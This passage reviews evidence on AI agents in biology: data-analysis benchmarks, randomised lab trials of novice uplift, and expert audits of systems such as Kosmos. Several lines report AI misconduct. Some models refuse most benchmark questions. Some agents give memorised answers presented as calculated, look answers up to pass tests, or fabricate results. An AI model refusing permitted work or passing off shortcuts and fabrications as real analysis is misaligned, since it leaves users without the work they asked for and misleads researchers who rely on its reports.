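Shaked and Nagisetty used the same ten labels and added three for answers that included too much, included too little or used the wrong selection criterion. For most combinations, placeholder data made up at most 7% of the labels. The exception was Grok 4.3, with 20%. In a separate grouping of failures by description, half of the grouped Grok 4.3 failures were answers written from memory instead of calculated from the data.

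The most common failure in every combination was returning far too many or too few results, which accounted for 25% to 71% of the labels. Some agents returned the same number of top genes for every group of cells, regardless of the instructions. Others tested only their own list of candidate genes instead of the whole dataset. An LLM judge also assigned these labels, in this case Claude Opus 5, another of the models under test. Its labels were fairly consistent when it repeated the labelling, but Shaked and Nagisetty did not compare them with human judgements.

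### Formatting errors

Some failures in *BixBench3* were formatting errors rather than scientific ones. Claude Opus 5 came seventh, with a score of 0.41, largely because it did not follow the required format in three tasks. In a plant study, for example, it replaced the requested column names with the names of plant strains, and the marking program treated the columns as missing. Excluding these three tasks for all models moves Claude Opus 5 to second place, with 0.455 against 0.458 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

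The two sets of figures imply that Claude Opus 5 averaged only about 0.13 on the three tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 0.6. If Claude Opus 5 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on those tasks, the two would have tied for first place overall. A biologist who opened the file would probably have understood it, so the official score understates how well Claude Opus 5 can analyse data. The errors still matter in an automated pipeline, because a program that expects one column name will stop or give wrong results when it finds another. Most other models followed the same instructions.

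### When the agent has to choose the method

The instructions in BixBench3 specify the methods, so a high score would show that an agent can carry out a plan, but not that it can make one. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), which OpenAI published in June 2026, tests whether agents can make the plan. The benchmark has 129 problems in genetics and related fields. In each, the agent gets messy data and a quantity to estimate, with almost no guidance on how to do it. Each problem contains between 3 and 13 dependent decisions, with a median of 6, and a plausible mistake at any of them leads to a different answer.

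In one of the published problems, the agent has to estimate the risk that a couple's child will inherit a genetic disease after one partner has tested negative as a carrier. It must first decide which measurements indicate a real carrier, then use control samples to work out how often the test misses carriers in each ancestry group. Finally, it must estimate how common carriers are among all potential partners, though only some of them have been tested. An agent that uses only the tested partners for this estimate gets the wrong answer even if its earlier steps were right.

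GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time, and its more expensive Pro version passed 31.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model from any other developer, passed 16.0%. If a problem requires six independent decisions, all of which must be right, a pass rate of 28.7% corresponds to getting each decision right about 81% of the time, so an agent can get most decisions right and still fail most problems.

But the errors were clearly not independent. GPT-5.6 Sol had about ten attempts at each problem and never solved 45.7% of them. If every attempt at every problem had a 28.7% chance of success, it would have failed all its attempts on only about 3% of the problems. Some problems involve more decisions than others, which explains part of the difference, but most of it seems to come from particular decisions that the model gets wrong repeatedly, so repeating the analysis would not reveal the mistake.

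More reasoning can greatly improve a single model's results, even though the more expensive models in *BixBench3* were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose from 3.7% with reasoning turned off to 14.4% at the low setting and 28.7% at the highest.

### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho read models' explanations of their answers and found that weaker models often identified a problem in the data but did not change the analysis enough. One task was to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein from measurements of six fragments of the protein. The variant's apparent effect on two of the fragments disagreed with its effect on the other four. GPT-5.5 corrected for several other faults in the measurements but then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol left out the two discordant ones and got the right answer.

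This account of the difference between the two models is persuasive, but it rests on selected examples and on the models' own descriptions of what they did. Lex Flagel, one of the outside reviewers quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), had a different emphasis and thought that most agents were not cautious enough about faults in the data. The distinction matters to users because a careful reader has a chance of catching the error if an agent mentions a fault in its report and then ignores it, but not if the agent never detected the fault.

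### Whether low scores reflect bad analysis

Li and Ho also criticise long benchmarks that use real data. Many steps of a real analysis have several defensible choices, such as where to set the cutoff for a poor-quality sample, and a competent analyst may fail if the answer key allows only one. Suppose that at each of five steps, a good analyst has a 20% chance of making a reasonable choice that leads away from the expected answer. Only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of good analysts would then pass. Scores would fall as steps were added, even if nobody made a mistake.

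To avoid this, they simulated all their data, so they knew how each dataset was produced and could check that reasonable variations in method still passed. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found some serious faults, including a reference solution that was described as using a standard genetic method but implemented it incorrectly. OpenAI corrected or withdrew the faulty problems. The other 47 problems may contain similar mistakes, and some of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved could be among them.

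Li and Ho acknowledge that real datasets are larger than simulated ones and have gaps in their documentation and oddities that no one thought to simulate. There is also no measured human score. The reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem, but they did not estimate how often the expert would solve it correctly.

In June, OpenAI suggested that the benchmark might be saturated by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra was still far from saturating it in September, scoring 37.1% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, up from 28.7% in June. Using the newer score, GPT-6 Astra leads by about five points. OpenAI left out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refuse most of the questions.

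Progress has been much faster on some other long tasks. On Terminal-Bench Science, which covers research workflows in several sciences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%. The best current models might therefore do considerably better on BixBench3 than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.48 in August.

### Drawing conclusions from raw data

Two benchmarks from the company LatchBio go further and require the agent to reach a biological conclusion. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from single cells. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) presents SpatialBench-Long, whose data also record where in a tissue each measurement comes from. Neither benchmark prescribes a method. The agent states its conclusion using a fixed vocabulary and passes only if every part of the answer is right.

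The best combination of model and harness in scBench-Long, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs (25.4%). It attempted each of the 21 tasks three times and solved eight tasks at least once, but only two all three times. On the 24 tasks in SpatialBench-Long, three combinations tied for first, each passing eight of 72 runs (11.1%). Two used GPT-5.5 and the other Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Failed runs often contained a lot of correct work. In both benchmarks, LLM judges also marked each run against a rubric of the key decisions in the analysis. On average, failed runs earned 58.7% of the points in scBench-Long and 45.8% in SpatialBench-Long, while passing runs earned 75.9% and 72.2%. Passing runs still missed about a quarter of the points, so either some of the listed decisions are unnecessary or some runs reached the right answer by a poor route.

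The ambiguity that Li and Ho describe could explain some of the failures, since the agents were free to choose their methods. Diks and colleagues tried to limit it by keeping only conclusions they could reproduce from the data, which meant dropping many published claims. They accept that their marking may still reject some valid answers.

Several of the errors, however, are hard to explain as reasonable differences of opinion. In one task, the researchers swapped two labels in the data, so that cells labelled as single had been attached to a tumour cell, and vice versa. The measurements were unchanged, so an agent could have discovered the swap by examining them. Many models instead adjusted the result to match what the literature led them to expect. GPT-4 made a similar error when it listed human and mouse enzymes from papers about plants. An agent that adjusts results to fit expectations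 is likely to miss new findings.

In another task, agents compared tumour cells attached to immune cells with tumour cells on their own. Certain genes were more active in the attached cells. This could mean that the activity of these genes attracts immune cells, that contact with an immune cell switches the genes on, or that some of the RNA came from the immune cell. The data could not distinguish between these explanations, and the correct answer had to reflect that. None of the 17 combinations passed. According to Diks and colleagues, the models often found plausible patterns and then treated an association as evidence of a cause.

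### Routine pipelines

Agents look far better on *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026), which is built from ten common analyses, such as finding genetic variants or identifying viruses in a sample. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. All four models are older than the four that did best on BixBench3.

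The scores are high mainly because an LLM judge counted the steps an agent had demonstrably completed, under instructions to give evidence of completion priority over numerical accuracy. A run could get 100% with wrong numbers in the final file. The tasks were also smaller, because each had to run in under four hours on a computer with 48 GB of memory, which excluded work on large genomes such as the human one.

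Fa and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 four times on most of the tasks to see whether it gave the same results. For lists of genes or pathways, the average overlap between two runs was 0.43, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of 100 genes have this overlap if they share 60 genes. Some of the variation may come from defensible choices of settings, but a biologist who runs the analysis once will not know how much her list depends on those choices.

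The researchers also damaged one of the input files in each task, and the agent noticed in seven of the ten tasks. When they added an irrelevant file as a decoy, the agent used it by mistake in two tasks. A completion score cannot detect a failure to notice a damaged file, since the agent may still complete every remaining step.

### Short problems and long analyses

The results for isolated problems are more favourable. CompBioBench consists of 100 problems in computational biology, and *BixBench3* reports that models took 11 to 18 minutes per problem on average. Nair, Gunsalus and colleagues, who developed CompBioBench in 2026, concluded that agents are good at solving well-defined problems whose answers can be checked. This conclusion deserves as much weight as the low scores above, because much everyday data analysis consists of such problems, such as writing a script to convert one file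 format to another or running a statistical test on a finished table.

The two findings are compatible. An agent that solves 90% of isolated problems would fail about two analyses in five if each analysis needed five such solutions in a row. In a set of isolated problems, an error in one has no effect on the next. This is also true of *SpatialBench* (2025), the forerunner of SpatialBench-Long, because each of its 146 problems starts from a snapshot of the data taken just before the step being tested.

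The long benchmarks differ from one another too, in how much they leave to the agent and in what they count as success.

| Benchmark | Who chooses the method | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioAgent Bench | Mostly the agent | Completing the steps | 100% |
| BixBench3 | The tester | A file close to the published one | 48% |
| GeneBench-Pro | The agent | The right final numbers | 37.1% |
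| scBench-Long | The agent | Exactly the right conclusion | 25.4% |
| SpatialBench-Long | The agent | Exactly the right conclusion | 11.1% |

The results come from different models, so small gaps between scores mean little, but much of the range is probably due to differences in how the benchmarks define success. BioAgent Bench's top score would surely be lower if it required exactly the right conclusion, and the spatial benchmark would look much easier if it gave credit for each step completed.

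A biologist can also work between these extremes by giving the agent one step at a time and checking each result before it goes on. The analysis then becomes more like a series of isolated problems, if she can recognise a wrong result. The second round of OmicsBench is the closest test of this arrangement, but its feedback came from an answer key. The snail biologist would have to rely on her own judgement, and she may have little to compare the results with if the snail is poorly studied.

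## Trials with people in the laboratory and the rereading of their transcripts

All the tests so far score only the model's output. In a laboratory, a person also has to ask the question, read the answer and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong. For example, a new student might ask a model why her snail embryos are dying without mentioning that the laboratory changed its water supply last week. The model may then miss the cause, even if it answers direct questions about water quality well. Or it may list the cause among six suggestions, and she may try two of the others.

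A randomised trial measures what people achieve with an LLM, including the effects of these problems. An organiser of one such trial, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, explains that the result reflects both what the model can do and how well participants use it. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an LLM may differ from those who don't. For example, they may be keener or having more trouble with the task.

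In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own fields. It was unclear whether a beginner with the same model could do the work, which was a good reason to run a laboratory trial.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on hands-on laboratory tasks chosen for their relevance to biosecurity. They received objectives but no instructions and could not ask anyone for help.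 The scientists who assessed their work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes would have put the LLM group ahead, at 7.8%.

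The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that LLMs made no difference. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from access to LLMs. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, a difference that would have been easy to detect.

The trial does rule out an effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, far below 40%. The result is also lower than most forecasters expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 specialists in the field before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the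 LLM group. The specialists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, so they overestimated what beginners could do even without an LLM.

### Results for individual tasks

Besides the core tasks, here labelled A, B and C, there was a warm-up and an extension.

| Task | LLM group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Core task A | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
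| Core task B | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Core task C | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Extension | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no difference. The best evidence of a benefit is on task A. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the LLM group completed it, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test for improvement and did not correct for testing several tasks. However, the LLM group also completed task A about six days sooner on average, which is consistent with a real benefit.

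The LLM group's lead on task C comes partly from its lead on task A, because participants had to complete A before they could attempt C. The percentages correspond to 53 people completing A and 14 completing C in the LLM group, and 42 and 9 in the internet group. Among those who completed A, the success rates on C were therefore 26% and 21%, a smaller gap than among all participants.

Hong and colleagues also divided the core and extension tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards all the earlier ones, so a few extra people who get started can raise the rate on several steps at once. Their statistical analysis, which allows for this by using only the furthest step each person reached, still gives an 81% to 96% probability that LLMs helped, depending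 on the task.

Finally, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the full set of core tasks, the estimated factor was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the LLM group did slightly worse on that measure. The estimate is above 1 because the model is built on the assumption that effects on different tasks are related, so the tasks where the LLM group did better raise it. The assumption is reasonable, but they added this analysis after low completion rates had left the planned one with little power. The most likely interpretation of the whole trial is that LLMs gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none.

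### How the participants used the models

Participants in the LLM group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, though images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong with an experiment. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Between weeks two and eight, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

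People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to complete task A, the only core task with enough successes for this analysis. People who are stuck probably ask more questions, so this result does not show that heavier use is unhelpful. All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before the trial, but METR suggests that many may have been slow to learn how to use them effectively. If so, the trial underestimates what practised users could achieve.

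Users also have to decide when to believe an answer. The best figures on this come from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 physicians who answered questions about cases with and without an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM. When a physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

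Physicians resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without one. Advice with citations may have differed in other ways, but physicians evidently trusted it more whether or not it was right. A beginner in a laboratory is probably worse off than these physicians, because she often has no answer of her own to compare with the model's.

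### What the notebooks showed

The LLM group did worse than the internet group only on core task B. This task begins with a planning step, done entirely at a computer, in which participants choose materials from a list and decide how to combine them. Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials. The trial counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. It looked as if nearly everyone had planned well and then failed at the bench, which would make a lack of hands-on skill the main obstacle.

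Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reached a different conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested the right items along with others they didn't need, and some then used the wrong ones.

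The team therefore recoded the planning step according to what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a combination that could not work, and another four had the right items but an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 had a workable plan.

| LLM group, core task B | First coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Failed with an unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
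| Failed with a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Both columns show 12 successes, but the explanation for the 48 failures is very different. Twelve out of 60 is the success rate for the whole task, including planning. Thirty-one of the 60 people had plans that would have failed no matter who carried them out, so their results don't measure their manual skill. The success rate among the other 29, 12 out of 29, is a better measure of the hands-on part. Twelve out of 60 would also have been a fair measure of it if nearly all the plans had been good, as the first coding implied.

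Many people still had an unworkable plan in their last attempt, even though the trial lasted eight weeks and allowed unlimited attempts. They evidently did not find the mistake through their failed experiments. A beginner whose experiment fails may well blame her technique and repeat the same plan more carefully.

### Why the 41% is uncertain

Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate could reach 41%, but acknowledge that the people with unworkable plans might have failed at the bench even with workable ones. The plans were not assigned at random, so the people who found a workable one may have been more careful or more experienced, and therefore better at laboratory work too.

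If all 60 people had received a workable plan, and the other 31 had done as well as the 29 who did receive one, about 25 people would have succeeded in total. If those 31 had been half as successful with a workable plan, the total would have been about 18, or 31%. If they had all failed, it would have stayed at 12.

Coding people by their last attempt could bias the figure in either direction. Someone who started with a good plan, failed to carry it out at the bench and then switched to a bad one counts as a planning failure, which makes the hands-on success rate look too high. Someone who found a good plan only in the final week had little time to carry it out, which makes the rate look too low. Chance also adds uncertainty, because 12 successes among 29 people are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

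### Whether the models were to blame

A participant can misread or ignore a good answer, so the conversation records are needed to tell whether a bad plan came from bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, including several mistakes with serious consequences, and that poorly worded questions made their answers much worse. Hong and colleagues had also noticed frequent errors in the models' advice on task B, but the first coding hid how many people ended up with an unworkable plan.

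Because the model's answers depend on how a question is worded, it is hard to tell how much of an error is due to the model and how much to the user. An expert might have got the right answer from the same model by asking a better question, but the beginner got wrong advice and had little chance of knowing that her question was the reason.

The internet group had no LLMs and only 14 of its 76 members completed task B, so wrong advice from LLMs also cannot explain why beginners found the task so hard. It could explain why LLMs gave no advantage. The figures of 29 and 12 both come from the LLM group, so they do not show whether people without LLMs planned better or worse. Recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way would show this.

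Rodriguez and colleagues say that the consequential mistakes they found no longer occur with 2026 models. This is good evidence that the trial's result is out of date for task B. It does not mean that current models plan laboratory work reliably, since even GPT-6 Astra produced a working plan in only 27% of its attempts at BenchBench-Cloning's planning tasks.

### Novices working at a computer

Computer-based problems can test people's knowledge separately from their manual skill. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems of this kind from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some novices worked with several LLMs and others with the internet alone. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The researchers report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95%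 interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with LLMs still got more than four out of five answers wrong. Those rounded percentages differ by a factor of only 3.4, so the 4.16 may be a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), which would be about 3.9 for the same percentages. Either way, the improvement is large, which matters most for judging whether AI changes what novices can do. For a user who needs correct answers, the low accuracy of 17% matters more.

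Some of the low accuracy is due to strict marking. In several sets of tasks, participants had to select every correct statement from a list, so an answer with one mistake earned nothing. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with LLMs outscored experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison was not equal.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Some novices must have asked worse questions than those in the test, relied on a weaker model, or rejected correct answers. This agrees with what Rodriguez and colleagues found about poorly worded questions. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate what a novice gets from a model, even when no laboratory work is involved.

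The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so those results depend heavily on how those ten worked. They also alternated between working with and without LLMs, so what they learned with an LLM may have helped them later without one. A few participants found some of the test questions online.

### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that readers should treat AI evaluations like laboratory experiments and ask what each one measured and which claims that supports. By that standard, the Active Site trial shows what a particular group of beginners achieved with mid-2025 models, but its main result cannot explain why they failed. The notebooks show the stage at which people failed on one task. The computer-based study shows that LLMs help novices with problems on paper but provides no evidence about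 manual skill.

A lack of hands-on skill seems to have played a part, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. Some of these failures may be due to bad advice, since a model can give a correct plan but wrong instructions for carrying it out. Others may have run out of time. The lack of a teacher was not an absolute barrier, at least for core task A, which more than half of the internet group completed even though it relies on techniques that people normally learn from a mentor.

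Both explanations are probably right, but how much each contributes is unknown. A new trial could separate them by giving a randomly chosen group a correct plan at the start. If most of that group still failed, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle.

Of the two problems, wrong advice is more relevant to a trained biologist because she already has the manual skill. She is also more likely than the participants to recognise a plan that cannot work, and unlike them she can show it to a colleague.

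Opinions differ on what a repeat of the trial would find. Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could well help beginners more. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had seen the trial's results but not the reanalysis, so they may have attributed too much of the failure to a lack of manual skill.

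Such trials are slow. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out during the trial. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve.

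## Expert audits and red-teaming

Rodriguez and colleagues learned why beginners failed by reading the beginners' plans as well as counting their successes. An expert audit examines a model's finished work in the same way.

Suppose an agent gives the snail biologist a report on her RNA data. An auditor first splits the report into separate claims: 412 genes are more active in the warm tanks, one of them helps other molluscs survive heat, and the snails stop laying because they divert energy to repair. The auditor then works out what each claim is based on. The auditor can check the number of genes by repeating the analysis and the role of the gene by reading papers. The explanation for why the snails stop laying depends on both, so the auditor has to judge whether it follows from them.

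Tracing a conclusion to its evidence is worthwhile even when the conclusion looks right. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* examined AI judgements of how prone medical trials were to bias. The model often agreed with human reviewers although the trial reports did not contain the evidence for its judgement, a problem that comparing the judgements alone would not have revealed.

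### The audit of Kosmos

Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. That was too much to check in full, so they extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts had to find the evidence themselves because they did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

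They judged 79.4% of the statements to be accurate. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Kind of statement | What the expert had to do | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeat the analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Literature | Look for support in published work | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Decide whether it follows from the results | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

With 102 statements, the true overall rate could be from about 71% to 86%. The rate for interpretations is much less certain, at roughly 36% to 77%, but the gap between interpretation and data analysis is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

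One of the refuted statements was that two substances in mouse brains were strongly correlated. An expert who repeated the analysis found only a weak, non-significant correlation. The expert concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice, which a reader of the report would have had no reason to suspect.

A typical run produces three or four accounts of a discovery, each with about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims in each account would be wrong. Some of these errors would be harmless, but the reader would have to check the claims to find out which.

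The audit has some weaknesses. Edison Scientific, which built Kosmos, also chose the reports and organised the audit. When experts first answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so a few statements may have passed in a clearer form than the one Kosmos wrote. Mitchener and colleagues do not report whether a second expert would have reached the same verdicts.

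### Why interpretations fare worse

A claim about data needs only a correct analysis, but an interpretation also needs a result large enough to matter and alternative explanations that are less likely. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos does badly at interpretation because it treats statistical significance as scientific value. Their experts also noticed that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

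One of Kosmos's refuted interpretations was that the brain remodels its cell membranes to cope with cold. Kosmos's evidence was that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane lipid in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The expert doubted that such a small difference could preserve membrane function and pointed out that untreated mice, at 30.6%, fell between the two groups.

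But the same expert also wrote that there was not enough information, which sounds more like "unsure" than "refuted". Some of the eight rejected interpretations may therefore be unproven rather than wrong.

The marking rules also inflated the scores for interpretations. Experts had to assume that the underlying results were correct, so a sensible conclusion from a false result counted as supported. If those results were right as often as the data statements were, only about half of the interpretations would both follow logically and rest on a correct result (0.579 × 0.855 = 0.495).

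### Testing discoveries against chance

A statement can also be accurate but mean very little, because in a dataset with thousands of genes, some will correlate with almost anything. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) therefore tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation by checking how often randomly chosen genes would do as well.

Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, the opposite of the predicted direction. About 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong, positive or negative. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but four cell lines are too few to settle the question, since even a perfect ranking in either direction would occur by chance one time in 12. Kosmos's more important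 failure was presenting a result from four data points as a discovery.

The second hypothesis was that two genes predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. About a third of random genes did at least as well as one of them, *OGT*. The other, *CDO1*, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this a well-supported discovery.

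That seems too generous, because Kosmos had analysed the same data. If it searched all the genes for a strong correlation, it would have found dozens with correlations as strong as that of *CDO1*. A comparison with random genes is a fair test only if the researcher chose the gene before looking at the data. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused the data, and a test on new cell lines would settle the question.

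The third hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment. Given two patients, the set correctly predicted which would relapse first about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than about 98% of random gene sets, but the size of its effect on risk was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat reasonably classify the result as uncertain.

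### What a report leaves out

An auditor can check every claim in a report and still miss a dataset that the report should have used. Finding such a gap takes someone who knows the field. In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems three research problems, then worked on the same problems themselves with AI assistance.

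One problem was to identify patients with inflammatory diseases who will not respond to treatment. Kosmos ran for about eight hours and produced a convincing report that claimed several major discoveries. But it had missed two highly relevant datasets, a serious gap in a field where many studies have only tens of patients. It had also treated two other, nearly identical datasets as independent, so a pattern found in one would reappear in the other without confirming it. A report could have these flaws even if every number in it were reproducible.

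For this problem, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the literature and planned an analysis, then stopped without downloading any data, and it clearly said so. This is also a failure, but a user can deal with it at once.

In another problem, the systems had to read chemical structures drawn in papers. They often recognised a compound's name in the text and looked up its structure online, so a correct answer did not show that they could read the drawing. Gulluoglu and colleagues also found errors and fabrications by inspecting the systems' intermediate files. *The more you automate, the less you see*, an audit of AI systems that do machine-learning research, likewise concludes that many methodological failures cannot be detected from the finished paper alone.

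Kosmos matched the human expert at predicting properties of possible drugs. On the inflammatory diseases, the human-led models were also weak. They scored about 0.61 to 0.63 on a study they had not seen, where 0.5 is guessing. Kosmos scored 0.51 with the data the researchers had cleaned. The case studies are therefore better evidence of particular errors than of a large gap between people and AI.

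Auditors make mistakes too. Gulluoglu and colleagues report that Claude Code's program for reading structures had an average precision of 11% and recall of 21%, but they seem to have swapped the two figures. For one paper with 17 drawn molecules, the program returned 11 structures, nine of them correct. That is a precision of 82% and a recall of 53%, but their table gives the reverse.

Agrawal and colleagues had published similar case studies in January 2026, in *Can AI Conduct Autonomous Scientific Research?* They gave eight AI systems two real tasks from drug design, and none succeeded, according to Gulluoglu and colleagues. Kosmos succeeded at predicting drug properties six months later, which may reflect progress or an easier task.

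Omissions are also common in simpler work, such as extracting information from papers. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* classified 164 errors that o3-mini, an older model, made on this task. In 83 cases the model left out something the source paper contained, and in 14 it invented data. Some omissions may have occurred because the model could not read figures.

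Newer models seem to fabricate less. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* tested models on papers about microbes and cancer and found that fabrications were infrequent and came mostly from smaller models. Omissions were more common, though most were differences in emphasis. The models also found relevant details that individual experts had missed. To measure omissions, an auditor has to read the source first and list what the answer should contain, which takes longer than checking what it does contain.

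### Checking designs in the laboratory

An expert usually cannot tell from a newly designed protein's sequence whether it will work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed to bind five targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets.

This rate can be very useful in screening, where a laboratory makes many candidates and keeps the ones that work. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. With 10 designs, the chance is 69%. In practice, the success rate probably varies between targets, so a laboratory with a difficult target might test 20 designs and find none that bind.

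At the same rate, a biologist who picks one design without testing it will be wrong about eight times out of nine, so she has to test every design she intends to use. Even a protein that binds may be unstable, stick to other molecules or have no useful effect.

Screening protein designs works because each test takes little effort compared with the value of a success and gives a clear answer. Kosmos's interpretations are right much more often, but each may take months of experiments to test, so a wrong one can waste far more work than a failed protein design.

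Laboratory results also show whether a model's gains on computer-only tests carry over to real research. In describing an earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, OpenAI wrote that such tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores make a model more useful in the real world.

### Errors in the answer key

Experts can also audit the tests themselves. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. FutureHouse, which created LAB-Bench, then used a literature-search agent and independent experts to check the official answers to the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on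 interpretation.

The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes the errors partly to reviewers spending only a few minutes on each question and not having to check its accuracy fully. Ríos blames the makers' decision to keep only questions that leading models got wrong.

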